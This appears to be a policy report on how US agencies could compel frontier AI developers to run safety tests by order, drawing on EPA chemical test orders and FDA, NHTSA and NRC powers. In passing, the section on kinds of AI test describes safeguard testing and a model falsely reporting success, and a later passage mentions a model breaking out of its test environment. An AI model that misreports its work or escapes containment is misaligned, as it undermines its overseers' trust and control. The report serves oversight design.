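# Ordering AI developers to run safety tests without lengthy rulemaking

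## What it means to order a safety test instead of writing a rule

A test order is a government agency's binding demand that a named company run a specified test on its product and submit the results. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can issue one to a chemical maker under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) when it lacks the data to judge a chemical's risks, as EPA's *TSCA Section 4 Test Orders* explains. The usual alternative is rulemaking, in which the agency publishes a draft rule, takes public comments, and then issues a final rule that binds every company it covers.

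The same choice arises for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Developers replace these models every few months, so a testing rule that takes years to write is finished after the models that prompted it have left the market.

### How a US agency makes a rule

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) sets the basic procedure for federal agencies. Its section on rulemaking, which Justia's *Sec. 553* (2023) reproduces, is short, and the steps are these:

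1. The agency publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The notice cites the agency's legal authority and gives either the draft text or a description of the issues.
2. Anyone interested may send in data, views and arguments, and the agency must consider them.
3. The agency publishes the final rule with a concise statement of its basis and purpose.
4. The rule takes effect, normally no sooner than 30 days later.

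An agency could finish in months if it only had to follow that text, but most of the time goes into work that the four steps leave out. Before the notice, staff have to study the problem and draft the rule. Under a 1993 executive order, the agency must also send significant rules to the White House budget office, often with a cost-benefit analysis. Agencies should allow at least 90 days for the office to review a final rule, according to *Reg Map 2020* (2020), a federal chart of the process. The final rule must also be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, so an agency that changes the rule too much after reading the comments may have to publish a new notice and start again. For major rules, roughly those with a yearly economic effect of $100 million or more, another statute extends the 30-day wait to 60 days.

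The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined 16 rules in *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) and found that they took about four years on average to complete, with a range from about one year to nearly fourteen. GAO drew the rules at random from a handful of health, safety, environmental and financial regulators and warned that they did not represent all rules. The advocacy group Public Citizen studied a wider set of rules. Economically significant rules took 2.4 years on average, and those finished in 2016 took 3.8 years, according to Safety+Health's *Public Citizen*, a trade magazine's account of that study. Some agencies add an early round of comment before drafting a proposal. Economically significant rules that went through this step took 4.4 years on average, according to Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights*.

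Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* argues that the complaint that rulemaking is broken relies on anecdotes about unusually slow rules. That objection is fair for cases like the federal rule on silica dust at work, which took more than 19 years, but it is weaker against averages. The dispute hardly matters for AI, because even the fastest of the sixteen rules GAO reviewed took about a year.

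Public comment delays a rule, but it also gives companies fair warning of a change in the law and gives the agency a chance to catch its own mistakes. An agency that issues an order instead has to get those benefits some other way or do without them.

### Faster kinds of rule

The APA has a shortcut. An agency may skip notice and comment if it finds, for good cause, that they are "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". The usual product is an interim final rule, which binds companies as soon as the agency publishes it and invites comments afterwards. (A close relative, the direct final rule, suits only uncontroversial matters, because a single adverse comment normally obliges the agency to withdraw it.)

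Agencies regularly issue a small share of their important rules without prior notice. According to GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), they issued 1,177 major rules between January 2013 and January 2025, and 116 of those were interim final rules with no prior notice. The agencies claimed good cause for 82 of the 116. Most of the rest relied on another statute or on a different exception in the APA. The COVID-19 pandemic accounts for much of the total. Agencies issued 45 major rules by these faster routes in 2020, compared with three to ten a year before the pandemic. The word "interim" can mislead, because agencies issued no later final rule for 64 of the 116.

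Courts read the good cause exception narrowly. The Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2016, updated 2025) collects the cases. One federal appeals court let the aviation regulator impose safety rules immediately on Hawaiian helicopter tours after seven fatal accidents in nine months. Another refused to let the energy regulator skip comment to stop developers from rushing damaging projects through before stricter rules arrived, because the regulator had no evidence that they would. Courts also expect an agency that claims an emergency to have acted quickly itself. An agency that wanted an emergency rule on AI testing would therefore have a much stronger case with a documented incident than with a forecast of what the next model might do.

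The limits on issuing rules without advance notice may be loosening. *The Good Cause Exemption* (2024) argues that a 2020 Supreme Court decision, *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania*, could let agencies issue interim final rules without showing good cause. The Congressional Research Service reads the decision more narrowly, saying that a court may treat the missing notice as harmless if the agency takes comments afterwards and then issues a proper final rule.

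Even a rule issued quickly is a general rule, so it has to describe a test that makes sense for every model it covers. And because the APA counts amending a rule as rulemaking, an agency that wants to update the test must either go through the full procedure or find good cause again.

### Rules, orders and the choice between them

The National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* (APA) defines a rule as an agency statement "of general or particular applicability and future effect" that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy. It defines an order as the final disposition of any matter other than rulemaking, including the grant or refusal of a licence. It calls the process that produces an order "adjudication", even when nothing like a trial takes place.

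In everyday use, a rule governs a class of companies from now on, while an order decides something about a named company. But the statutory definition of a rule includes statements of "particular" applicability, so a command that tells one company what to do in future can also fit it. A developer ordered to run a test could therefore argue that the order was really a rule issued without the required notice. The safest answer to that argument is a statute that expressly lets the agency act by order, as the chemicals statute does.

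Where Congress has given an agency power both to write rules and to issue orders, the agency may usually choose between them. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's 1947 decision in *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* The managers of a utility holding company had bought its preferred stock while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering their plans to reorganize the company. No rule forbade the purchases and nobody alleged fraud, but the SEC refused to let the managers convert those shares into stock of the new company on the same terms as other holders. The Court rejected that decision in 1943 because the SEC had relied on principles from court decisions that did not support it. The SEC then reached the same result for reasons drawn from its statute and its own experience, and in 1947 the Court upheld it.

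The Court said that agencies should make new policy through rules as far as possible, but that they need to act case by case when they could not have foreseen a problem, have too little experience with it to fix a firm rule, or face a problem too specialized and variable for a general rule to capture. All three situations describe AI testing rather well. Under the two *Chenery* decisions, a court judges an order only by the reasons the agency gave for it, so an agency with a good case loses if its order is badly reasoned.

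In *NLRB v. Bell Aerospace Co.* (1974), the Court confirmed that an agency may choose between deciding case by case and writing a rule. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which oversees union elections, had ruled that a company's purchasing staff could unionize. The Court thought the Board had misread the law on managers, but it held that the Board could decide case by case whether such staff could unionize, because their duties differed so much from company to company.

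This freedom is now contested. In March 2026 the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, which covers four states including Ohio and Michigan, refused to enforce an NLRB order against the distiller Brown-Forman. The order rested on a standard the Board had announced in an earlier case, *Cemex*. According to the summary in State Bar of Michigan's *Brown-Forman Corp. v. National Labor Relations Bd* (2026), the court found that the Board had not derived the standard from the facts of *Cemex* and had not needed it to resolve that dispute. One judge dissented, relying on *Bell Aerospace*. A former NLRB chair quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Court Skepticism Over NLRB Labor Policy Power Set to Spread* (2026) expects other appeals courts to follow the majority. Some scholars would welcome that. Lawson and Postell (2024) call the usual account of *Chenery* a serious overreading and think that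 lawmaking by adjudication raises real constitutional doubts.

An order that requires one developer to test one model, for reasons specific to that model, should be upheld even under the Sixth Circuit's view. The order might not be upheld if it uses that developer's case to announce a testing regime for the whole industry.

Issuing an order instead of a rule does not give an agency authority over AI testing that Congress has not granted. *Chenery* concerned the form of a decision that a statute had already entrusted to the SEC. In *National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA*, the Supreme Court in 2022 halted an emergency vaccination standard from the workplace safety regulator, calling agencies "creatures of statute" that hold only the authority Congress has provided. The Court also said that year in *FEC v. Cruz*, which ElectionJudgments reproduces, that an agency has no power to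 act without a statute.

### From voluntary agreement to stop order

Governments can use more or less force to get safety information about a model. Voluntary agreements use the least, and the United States mostly relies on them. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, access to their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their existing agreements, so all five companies now take part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The older agreements date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. In September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies also signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that provides for internal and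 external auditors to assess safety, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

The table shows six levels of compulsion for one worry, that a new model can break into computer networks. Apart from the CAISI agreements, the examples are hypothetical.

| Instrument | What the company has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | Only what it has agreed to do | Developers let CAISI try their models before release |
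| Information request | Produce documents or write answers | The agency asks how the developer decides that a model is safe to release |
| Order to hand over existing results | Submit the results of tests it has already run | The agency demands the scores and logs from the developer's own hacking tests |
| Test order | Run a new, specified test and report the results | The developer must set the model to attack a series of practice networks and report how many it enters |
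| Access order | Open the model to government testers | The agency's staff run the practice-network test themselves |
| Stop order | Suspend or restrict supply | The developer must withhold the model from customers |

People often confuse demands for existing results, test orders and access orders, and a call for AI companies to "share safety data" could mean almost any of them. A demand for existing results yields only the results of tests the developer chose to run, so if it never tested the model against a network, it has nothing to hand over. A test order produces evidence that did not exist before. An access order also produces new evidence, but the government does the testing, so it needs its own skilled testers and computing power. CAISI's agreements resemble access orders in what they deliver, but companies don't have to sign them.

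To issue a stop order, an agency generally has to show some reason to think a product is dangerous, whereas it orders a test because nobody knows yet. Under the chemicals statute, for example, EPA can order tests if it finds that a chemical *may* present an unreasonable risk and it needs the information to find out whether it does.

Legal authority to use one of these instruments does not include authority to use the others. An agency's power to demand a company's files does not by itself let the agency make the company run an experiment. Whether regulators can compel AI testing quickly therefore depends mainly on their power to order tests, not on their power to request documents or impose bans.

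### Three kinds of AI test

A capability test measures what a model can do at its best. For example, testers might give it code with known flaws and count how many it finds and exploits. The result depends heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, training and computing power that testers use to draw out the model's full ability. A low score may mean that the model is weak, or only that the testers did not try hard enough.

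A safeguard test measures whether a model's protections against misuse hold. Testers might pose as a criminal who wants working attack code, rephrase the request in hundreds of ways, and record how long the model keeps refusing. A model can pass even if it is able to write the code.

A propensity test measures what a model tends to do when left to act on its own. Testers might give it a long office task that it cannot complete and see how often it reports success anyway. Pushing the model toward a particular answer, as a capability test requires, would spoil this test.

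An order that told a developer only to test its model for hacking risk would leave the main decision to the developer, which is whether to switch the safeguards off and measure what the model can do or leave them on and measure how often it refuses. The two tests could lead to opposite conclusions about the risk.

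## How the US chemicals regulator orders a test, step by step

Section 4 of TSCA lets EPA make chemical companies run tests at their own expense, and it is the fullest working model of a test order. Until 2016 EPA could compel those tests only by writing a rule, so its history also shows what an agency gains by switching to orders.

### Why testing by rule failed

When Congress passed TSCA in 1976, it let more than 62,000 chemicals already in use stay on the market without a safety review. To require tests on one of them, EPA had to write a rule. It first had to find that the chemical "may present an unreasonable risk" or entered the environment in substantial quantities, that existing data were too limited to predict its effects, and that testing was necessary to fill the gap. Marrapese, Watson and Amick (2026), in *What the “New TSCA” Has Accomplished*, explain that EPA often needed the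 test data to make the finding that would let it require the tests.

EPA issued only 130 test rules in more than 30 years, according to Bergeson and Engler's *TSCA Chemical Safety* (2026). Otherwise, it negotiated enforceable testing agreements with companies, modelled the worst case, or judged a chemical by others with a similar structure.

### What Congress changed in 2016

The 2016 amendment, known as the Lautenberg Act, let EPA require tests by order. It also added a new ground for requiring them, section 4(a)(2), which lets EPA demand new information when it needs it for one of several listed tasks. The main one is a risk evaluation, the formal study in which EPA decides whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk. Under section 4(a)(2), EPA has to show only that it can't do the evaluation properly without the data, not that the chemical may be dangerous.

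EPA can still use the older ground, in section 4(a)(1), and can now do so by order. But the new ground probably mattered as much as the power to issue orders. If Congress had only let EPA issue orders on the old finding, EPA would still have had to write the same circular justification, though in a shorter document. A legislature that wanted AI test orders would also have to decide what the agency must show before issuing one.

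The amendment also requires EPA to finish evaluating a high-priority chemical within three years, as the D.C. Circuit (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington, noted. Issuing a test rule could take most of that time before any laboratory started work.

In return, EPA took on new duties:

- An order under section 4(a)(2) must carry a statement of need. In it EPA identifies the need for the new information, describes how it used the information it already had, justifies any tests on vertebrate animals, and explains why it chose an order over a rule or a consent agreement.
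- EPA must use tiered testing, which means running cheap screening tests first and requiring costlier ones only if the results call for them. It may skip the screening stage if it already has information that justifies the advanced test.
- EPA must reduce or replace tests on vertebrates as far as is practicable and scientifically justified.

### The legal finding and the statement of need

EPA's first order under the new power covered C.I. Pigment Violet 29, which manufacturers use in car paint, plastics, printing ink and artists' colours. The pigment was one of the first ten chemicals EPA evaluated under the amended law, and the draft evaluation concluded that it posed no unreasonable risk to health. The Environmental Protection Network, a group of former EPA staff, reports in *EPN Comments on Revised Draft TSCA Risk Evaluation for Pigment Violet 29* (2020) that the agency's outside scientific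 advisers raised numerous concerns about the draft.

At the end of February 2020, EPA ordered tests on C.I. Pigment Violet 29 from BASF Colors & Effects USA and Sun Chemical, which owned the only US plant making the pigment. The legal finding was simply that EPA needed the information for its risk evaluation. In the statement of need in its *TSCA Section 4(a)(2) Test Order for C.I. Pigment Violet 29* (2020), EPA also had to explain what was wrong with the data it already held.

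EPA had two doubts. The draft evaluation relied on the claim that the pigment barely dissolves in water or in octanol, a solvent that stands in for body fat. A substance that doesn't dissolve is hard for the body to absorb. But the solubility study behind that claim was only a summary, and it gave a detection limit of 0.07 milligrams per litre while reporting values as low as 0.006, less than a tenth of that limit.

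The other doubt was about the size of the dust particles, which EPA had assumed were fairly large. In November 2019 Sun Chemical sent data showing an average particle diameter of 43 nanometres, about a thousand times smaller, and later explained that the particles also clump together. EPA could not tell how much of the dust in the plant was fine enough to reach deep into workers' lungs. Its air samples came mainly from one day and one shift, and were taken using a method meant for general nuisance dust.

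This is a good model for the main part of an order. EPA named studies, listed their flaws, and tied each flaw to a conclusion that depended on the studies. It put much less work into explaining why it chose an order over a rule or a consent agreement, saying only that an order would get the information faster.

The American Chemistry Council (2023), the industry's trade association, complained in a court brief that nearly every later order repeated that explanation almost word for word. It also argued that a gap in the data does not always create a need for data, because some missing facts would not change the outcome of an evaluation. The association represents companies that pay for the tests, but the distinction is sound, since the statute requires that the information be necessary. In July 2024 the D.C. Circuit voided one of EPA's later orders, and Bloomberg Law's *Industry Wins First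 Case Fighting EPA’s Chemical Test Authority* (2024) reports that the court sent it back for EPA to publish the analyses that Congress required.

### Choosing the tests

In the Pigment Violet 29 order, EPA asked for all three measurements at once rather than in tiers. Its orders on PFAS, a large family of long-lasting industrial compounds often called "forever chemicals", show how tiers work. In June 2022 EPA ordered tests on a PFAS used in fire-fighting foam. EPA's *List of Chemicals Subject to Section 4 Test Orders* shows a solubility test in the first tier and animal inhalation studies in the second. A later order on a PFAS used to make plastics and textiles starts with basic properties such as melting point and vapour pressure, moves on to laboratory tests for genetic damage and absorption through skin, and makes some of the animal studies depend on earlier results.

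The American Chemistry Council accused EPA of ignoring the duty to test in tiers. The accusation looks fair for the orders EPA issued to support risk evaluations, since EPA lists no tiers for any of them, but all five PFAS orders have tiers.

EPA usually specifies the test method by citing a numbered guideline from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that publishes standard laboratory procedures. This saves a great deal of drafting, because a qualified laboratory ordered to follow "OECD 105" would know how to measure solubility in water. For Pigment Violet 29, EPA attached a modified version of that guideline because the substance hardly dissolves. For the dust, it named a workplace sampling method, NIOSH 0600, that captures only the particles small enough to breathe deep into the lungs.

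If no suitable guideline exists, EPA may have to write a protocol from scratch, and it can make mistakes. In January 2021 it told companies to measure chemicals on workers' hands with a wipe test. A firm that manages testing for companies that receive orders later complained that nobody had validated the protocol for that purpose, and that the equipment was either incompatible with the chemicals or not on sale. The same firm doubted that a laboratory could run an ordered test on midge larvae with the solvent trans-1,2-dichloroethylene. EPA let the companies run a trial, which supported the firm's doubts, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *B&C® Consortia Management Comments Quoted in Inside EPA Article* (2026). The firm has an interest in making orders look burdensome, but these are specific technical failures, and an agency ordering AI tests without a library of standard methods would face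 more of them.

### Estimating the cost and getting clearance

EPA must estimate how much time and money recipients will need to comply with an order, and it may have to ask laboratories for prices. If it makes the same demand of ten or more people or companies, the Paperwork Reduction Act then requires it to send the estimate to the White House budget office for clearance. EPA skipped this step for Pigment Violet 29 because there were only two recipients. An order to a single AI developer should be exempt for the same reason.

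In December 2020 EPA asked the budget office for a general clearance to cover future orders. EPA's *Supporting Statement for a Generic Information Collection Request (ICR)* (2020) assumed ten orders a year, covering about 70 chemicals between them, and estimated that each year's orders would cost roughly $30 million. Its itemized tables add up to only about $7.7 million a year for all kinds of section 4 testing. Industry groups said EPA had underestimated the cost, and EPA replied that its data did not yet include any experience with orders. The budget office approved the request with conditions. To meet them, EPA wrote guidance for recipients and planned to talk to companies before issuing each order.

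The American Chemistry Council put the price of most single tests between tens of thousands and hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the price of a study of how a chemical affects breeding birds at more than $200,000. An order can include several tests.

### Finding the recipients

It can be hard to find out who makes a chemical. EPA searches its own databases and published safety data sheets, but companies may have claimed that their connection to the chemical is confidential. *EPA Publishes Additional Resources for Recipients of TSCA Section 4 Test Orders* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2022) explains that EPA generally sends orders to any company that made the chemical in the previous five years. A company therefore can't count on avoiding an order by stopping production shortly before it arrives. EPA doesn't always choose the right recipients, and it later removed some companies from seven of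 its 2022 orders.

EPA's choice of who receives an order can also make a test harder to run. For tests of consumer exposure, EPA sent its orders to the makers of the chemical instead of the makers of the consumer products. According to the American Chemistry Council, the chemical makers had to find and buy other companies' products to test.

### How long it takes EPA to issue an order

The table lists the times given in EPA's 2022 *Overview on Activities Involved in Issuing a TSCA Section 4 Order*.

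| Step | What EPA does | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Existing data | Reviews what data exist on the chemical's hazards and uses | Weeks to months |
| Tiers | Decides which screening results should trigger further tests | Weeks to months |
| Animal testing | Looks for ways to reduce or replace tests on vertebrates | Weeks to months |
| Method | Picks a guideline or writes a protocol, and consults experts | Often several months |
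| Extra detail | Adds conditions that the standard method leaves open | Weeks to months |
| Cost estimate | Works out the burden on recipients | Weeks to months |
| Budget office | Submits the estimate and waits for clearance | A month or more |
| Recipients | Identifies the companies and deals with confidentiality claims | A week to a month or more |
| Early contact | Finds the right person at each company and answers questions | Up to a few weeks |
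| Final review | Puts the draft through legal, technical and management checks | A few weeks |

Some of these steps can run at the same time, but others depend on earlier ones. For example, EPA can't estimate the cost of a test until it has chosen the test. EPA says an order takes at least six months to prepare. It expected to get faster as it built up templates and a collection of suitable methods.

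Six months is much shorter than the years a rule takes, but it is still a long time in AI. An agency ordering an AI test could skip some of the work, because it would have no animal testing to consider and would already know who the few frontier developers are. It would still have to review the existing evidence and settle on a method, which are among the slowest steps in EPA's process.

### What the company has to do

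EPA sent the Pigment Violet 29 order by email and courier, and it took effect five days after an official signed it. The companies then had five more days to choose one of five responses:

- run the tests
- join a consortium, a group of recipients that shares one set of tests and splits the bill
- ask for an exemption
- claim that the order did not apply to them
- stop making or importing the pigment

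EPA's later orders give companies four options, one of which is to submit existing data in place of a new test. The American Chemistry Council says this option rarely works. It says EPA rejected earlier studies that had followed the same protocols the agency was now ordering, and in some cases went almost two years without answering a submission. However, EPA records that it accepted existing information in place of three of the tests it ordered on two flame retardants.

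A company that chooses to test must submit a study plan. For Pigment Violet 29, the plan had to name the laboratory, identify the method, justify any change to it, and give supporting data on the sample. The plan was due 15 days after the order took effect, and testing had to begin by day 30. The solubility results were due on day 90 and the dust results on day 120. EPA based these deadlines on estimates from nine laboratories, and said it would normally extend them only for extraordinary problems that the company could neither expect nor control.

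The study plan is the main safeguard against a useless test. EPA's *Test Orders Under TSCA Section 4* (2022) tells companies not to begin testing until the agency has approved the plan, to follow the plan strictly, and to report any technical difficulty at once. EPA then reviews the final report and tells the company whether it has met the requirement.

The schedule for more complex tests depends on the laboratories. The American Chemistry Council counts 13 steps between the draft study plan and the final submission, including trial runs to find suitable doses. It says only one US contract laboratory with the required certification offers a full range of bird tests. EPA says long-term studies can take five years from the order to the final report.

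### Whether the Pigment Violet 29 tests changed the decision

The companies delivered all three studies. In October 2020, about eight months after the order, EPA published its *Revised Draft Risk Evaluation for C.I. Pigment Violet 29*, which drew on the new data. The final evaluation, published in January 2021, reversed the original conclusion and found an unreasonable risk, which EPA attributes to workers inhaling the pigment over long periods.

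It is doubtful that the ordered tests caused the reversal, although the dates alone make the order look like a clear success. EPA wrote in the order that it expected the solubility tests to confirm what it already believed, so the results could strengthen the evaluation but were unlikely to reverse it. Sun Chemical had provided the particle-size data, which did point toward a danger, in November 2019, three months before the order, in response to a request.

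The pigment makers' trade association complained that EPA had disregarded or discounted the dust monitoring results even though the monitoring had followed the approved plan, according to Coatings World's *Final PV29 Risk Evaluation Produces Mixed Conclusions* (2021). The association warned that this would make other companies hesitate the next time EPA issued orders. It had lost the argument over risk, so its account needs some caution.

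EPA also had new evidence that did not come from the order. National Law Review lists 24 full study reports that EPA had earlier treated as confidential. EPA lacked adequate data on how the pigment itself affects the lungs, so it relied on studies of another fine powder, carbon black, to judge what the dust might do. Toxic-Free Future (2020), an advocacy group, defended the comparison. The Environmental Protection Network had recommended a 90-day toxicity study, and it criticized EPA for ordering only solubility tests and dust monitoring.

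The order produced usable data quickly, partly because EPA asked for tests that were quick to run. The agency did not ask for the test that would have directly addressed the main uncertainty. An AI regulator in a hurry could easily make the same choice by ordering a benchmark that takes a week when its decision depends on something that takes months to measure.

Getting the data quickly did not lead to quick regulation either. EPA proposed restrictions on the pigment in January 2025, four years after the final evaluation. In late June 2026, companies were still waiting for the final rule, whose expected date on the government's agenda was July, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026).

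### The record since 2020

The table counts one order for each chemical in each round, however many companies received it.

| Date | Chemicals | Main tests |
|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | Pigment Violet 29 | Solubility, workplace dust |
| January 2021 | Seven solvents and two flame retardants | Harm to wildlife, workers' exposure |
| March 2022 | Eight of the same nine chemicals | Harm to birds and aquatic life, consumers' exposure |
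| June 2022 to October 2024 | Five PFAS | Physical properties, then health effects in tiers |

EPA issued 23 orders on 15 chemicals in the decade after Congress created the power. It once projected 75 orders a year for fiscal years 2023 to 2025, or about 225 in total, but issued four. In a 2024 rule on fees, it cut the projection to about 14 a year, but it didn't issue that many either, according to Prero, Culleen and colleagues (2025), in *Pesticides and Chemicals 2025 Annual Report*.

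The shortfall is clearest in the PFAS programme. EPA's 2021 testing strategy sorted these compounds into groups and picked 24 groups for a first phase, with plans to test one representative substance from each. This was a sensible way to learn about a huge class of chemicals without testing them all. But EPA ordered tests on only five substances, two of which were not on its original list. One of the last orders went to five companies, including Chemours and DuPont, as Xavier reported in *EPA Orders 5 Companies To Test For PFAS Used In Manufacturing*.

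The PFAS results have also been slow to arrive. In one of these orders EPA allowed a year for most first-tier tests and 390 days for the remaining one, with any further tests to follow. The June 2022 order on the fire-fighting chemical led to a lawsuit. By August 2025 EPA had told the court that it considered the order satisfied and would not require more testing, according to Bergeson and Engler. They blame haste in preparing the orders and an agency not equipped to run a testing programme. That fits EPA's own account, in which mostly the same staff wrote and administered the orders and supported the computer system for receiving the results.

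EPA expected to publish draft evaluations of the nine chemicals in the January 2021 round within about two years (EPA 2021). It finished the first evaluation in June 2025 and the second in May 2026, and a court-approved settlement requires the other seven by the end of 2026. Testing explains only part of the delay. EPA issued more orders in March 2022, saying it needed more data (EPA 2022), but it has also missed its deadlines across the whole chemicals programme.

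As of late June 2026, EPA had issued no test orders since October 2024, although the head of the agency promised in April 2025 to carry out a PFAS testing strategy under section 4. Beveridge & Diamond, a law firm that represents chemical companies, thinks new orders are unlikely until EPA has reviewed existing health and safety studies that manufacturers must submit by May 2027. In June 2026 EPA added 13 methods to its list of alternatives to animal testing, which would give it more options if it resumes issuing orders.

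Funding may also be an obstacle. EPA charges recipients a fee for each order, and its authority to collect fees was due to expire on September 30, 2026, unless Congress renewed it. Early that year, House and Senate committees circulated draft bills to renew it and make wider changes to TSCA. Marrapese and colleagues describe proposals in those drafts to change how EPA judges risk and reviews new chemicals, but mention none that would remove its power to order tests.

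## Test orders for pesticides, medicines, devices, cars and reactors

Several other US laws let an agency make demands of named companies without writing a rule first. The table compares five of these powers. Agencies can order new tests of pesticides, drugs and medical devices. The car safety regulator's order compels only reports. The nuclear regulator's letters compel new analysis and inspections, which go beyond handing over existing papers but stop short of running an experiment.

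| Power | When the agency can use it | First deadline | Penalty for refusal | New test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pesticide data call-in | The agency needs more data to keep a pesticide registered | 90 days to show steps toward getting the data | Suspension of the registration | Yes |
| Required drug study | New safety information points to a serious risk | The company proposes a timetable | A bar on shipping the drug, and fines of up to $10 million if the violation continues | Yes |
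| Device surveillance order | Failure could cause serious harm, or the device is a long-term implant, among other grounds | 30 days to submit a plan | Seizure, injunction or fines | Yes, in patients |
| Car crash-reporting order | The agency is looking for safety defects | One day after learning of a serious crash | Fines of up to $22,992 a day for each violation | No |
| Reactor information letter | The agency must decide whether to change, suspend or revoke a licence | Set in the letter | Action against the licence, and fines of up to $140,000 a day | New analysis only |

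The fines for drugs are those in the statute, the fines for cars are those in the 2021 order, and the fines for reactors are those in force in 2012. None includes later adjustments for inflation.

### Pesticides

No company may sell a pesticide in the United States until EPA has registered it. Under section 3(c)(2)(B) of the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA), EPA can later decide that it needs more data to keep the registration in effect. It then sends a notice called a data call-in to every company that has a registration for that pesticide. EPA does not have to find that the pesticide may be dangerous before sending the notice. Companies can share the cost of a study, and the law provides binding arbitration if they disagree about how to split it, as EPA's *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program; Policies and Procedures for Initial Screening* (2009) explains.

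EPA's dealings with AMVAC, the only maker of the weedkiller DCPA (Dacthal), show both the strength of this power and how slow the agency can be to use it. In 2013 EPA called for more than 20 studies, due by January 2016, according to Food Safety Magazine's *EPA Immediately Suspends Use of Herbicide Dacthal With Emergency Order*. One was a study of how DCPA affects the thyroid in adults and in the young before and after birth. EPA judged several of the studies it received insufficient, and AMVAC did not submit the thyroid study. In April 2022 EPA (2022) gave notice that it would suspend the registration of the concentrated product used to make other DCPA products.

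The thyroid study arrived four months later. In May 2023 EPA published an assessment that found health risks even for people wearing protective equipment. EPA briefly suspended the registration that year because other data were still missing, then lifted the suspension after AMVAC sent more data, according to Drugwatch's *Dacthal Weed Killer Suspended Over Health Risks to Unborn Babies* (2024). In August 2024 EPA used a separate emergency power to stop all sales and use because of the danger to fetal development. AMVAC then said it would withdraw its DCPA products, according to AIHA's *EPA Cancels All Registrations of Pesticide Dacthal, Seeks Public Comment* (2024).

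The threat of suspension apparently worked within months, but EPA waited more than six years after the deadline before making it. Farmworkers were exposed to DCPA throughout that time.

### Medicines and medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs based on trials that are often too small or too short to reveal rare harms. Since 2007, section 505(o)(3) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has let FDA require a study of a drug already on sale if new safety information points to a serious risk. FDA must first find that side-effect reports and its own monitoring of health records would not be enough to assess the risk. It can require a clinical trial only if a less burdensome study would not suffice. This resembles the tiered testing that the chemicals statute requires, except that FDA starts with existing records instead of a screening test.

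In March 2015 FDA required the makers of testosterone products to find out whether their products raise the risk of heart attack and stroke. The companies paid for one joint trial, which enrolled 5,246 men starting in 2018 and reported results in 2023. A heart attack, stroke or death from cardiovascular disease occurred in 7.0% of the men who took testosterone and 7.3% of those who took a placebo. FDA got a clear answer, but it took eight years. Even with a method as well established as the randomized trial, testing is slow when the harm takes years to appear.

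Under section 522 of the same act, FDA can order a medical device manufacturer to study how a device performs in patients if its failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences, or if it stays in the body for more than a year. Two narrower grounds cover devices for children and life-support devices used outside hospitals. FDA has 60 days to judge the manufacturer's plan. Under a 2012 amendment, the study must start within 15 months of the order, and FDA generally can't make it last more than three years.

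On May 6, 2011, FDA issued 145 of these orders to 21 makers of metal-on-metal hip replacements, in which a metal ball moves against a metal socket. The parts can shed cobalt and chromium as they wear. FDA wanted to know how much metal was in patients' blood and how often the hips caused harm. Most of these hips had reached the market without clinical trials, because FDA had cleared them as similar to older devices. In 2016 FDA required manufacturers to apply for full approval to keep selling metal-on-metal total hips, and none of those hips stayed on the US market.

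Many section 522 orders never produce a finished study, so the number of orders an agency issues is a poor measure of how much it learns. GAO reported in 2015 that 88% of the 392 device studies FDA had ordered since May 2008 were inactive, for example because FDA had merged several studies into one or the manufacturer had stopped selling the device.

### Cars and reactors

Car manufacturers certify their own vehicles and do not need approval from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) before selling them. NHTSA investigates defects afterwards, and the law lets it order companies to file reports as part of that work. In June 2021 it issued a Standing General Order to 108 companies that made or operated vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance.

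A company had to report a crash if the system had been on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. It had one day to report if the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag, required a tow truck or involved a pedestrian or cyclist. An update was due after ten days. NHTSA extended the one-day deadline to five days in 2025.

The first batch of data, published in June 2022, covered about ten months. Companies had reported 392 crashes involving driver assistance, 273 of them in Teslas, and 130 involving automated driving. NHTSA warned against using the figures to compare brands, because only some cars send crash data to the manufacturer automatically. In 2024 the robotaxi company Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million because its reports on a San Francisco crash had left out that its car dragged a pedestrian.

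NHTSA could move quickly because it only had to define a reportable crash and did not need a test method. An agency could write a similar order for AI incidents, such as a model breaking out of its test environment. But crash reports don't show how a car would behave in a situation it has not yet encountered on the road, and reports of AI incidents would have the same limit.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) went further after the Fukushima accident of March 2011. Section 50.54(f) of its regulations, a condition of every reactor licence, requires operators to give the NRC written statements under oath when it needs them to decide whether to change, suspend or revoke the licence. Unless the NRC is checking compliance with the existing licence, it must first explain in writing why the safety issue justifies the burden.

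On March 12, 2012, the NRC sent letters under this section to the operators of all 104 reactors then running. The letters told them to recalculate the earthquake and flood hazards at each site using current methods, and to inspect their existing protections on foot. Nobody had to test a reactor, but operators could not answer from their files either. (The NRC also issued separate orders that day requiring new safety equipment.)

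Plants in the central and eastern United States had 18 months for the earthquake work, and western plants had three years. The NRC later gave the central and eastern plants about six more months because the industry was updating the model that predicts how strongly the ground will shake. Although the NRC licensed every plant involved, it still had to wait for the updated model.

### The endocrine programme: thirteen years to the first order

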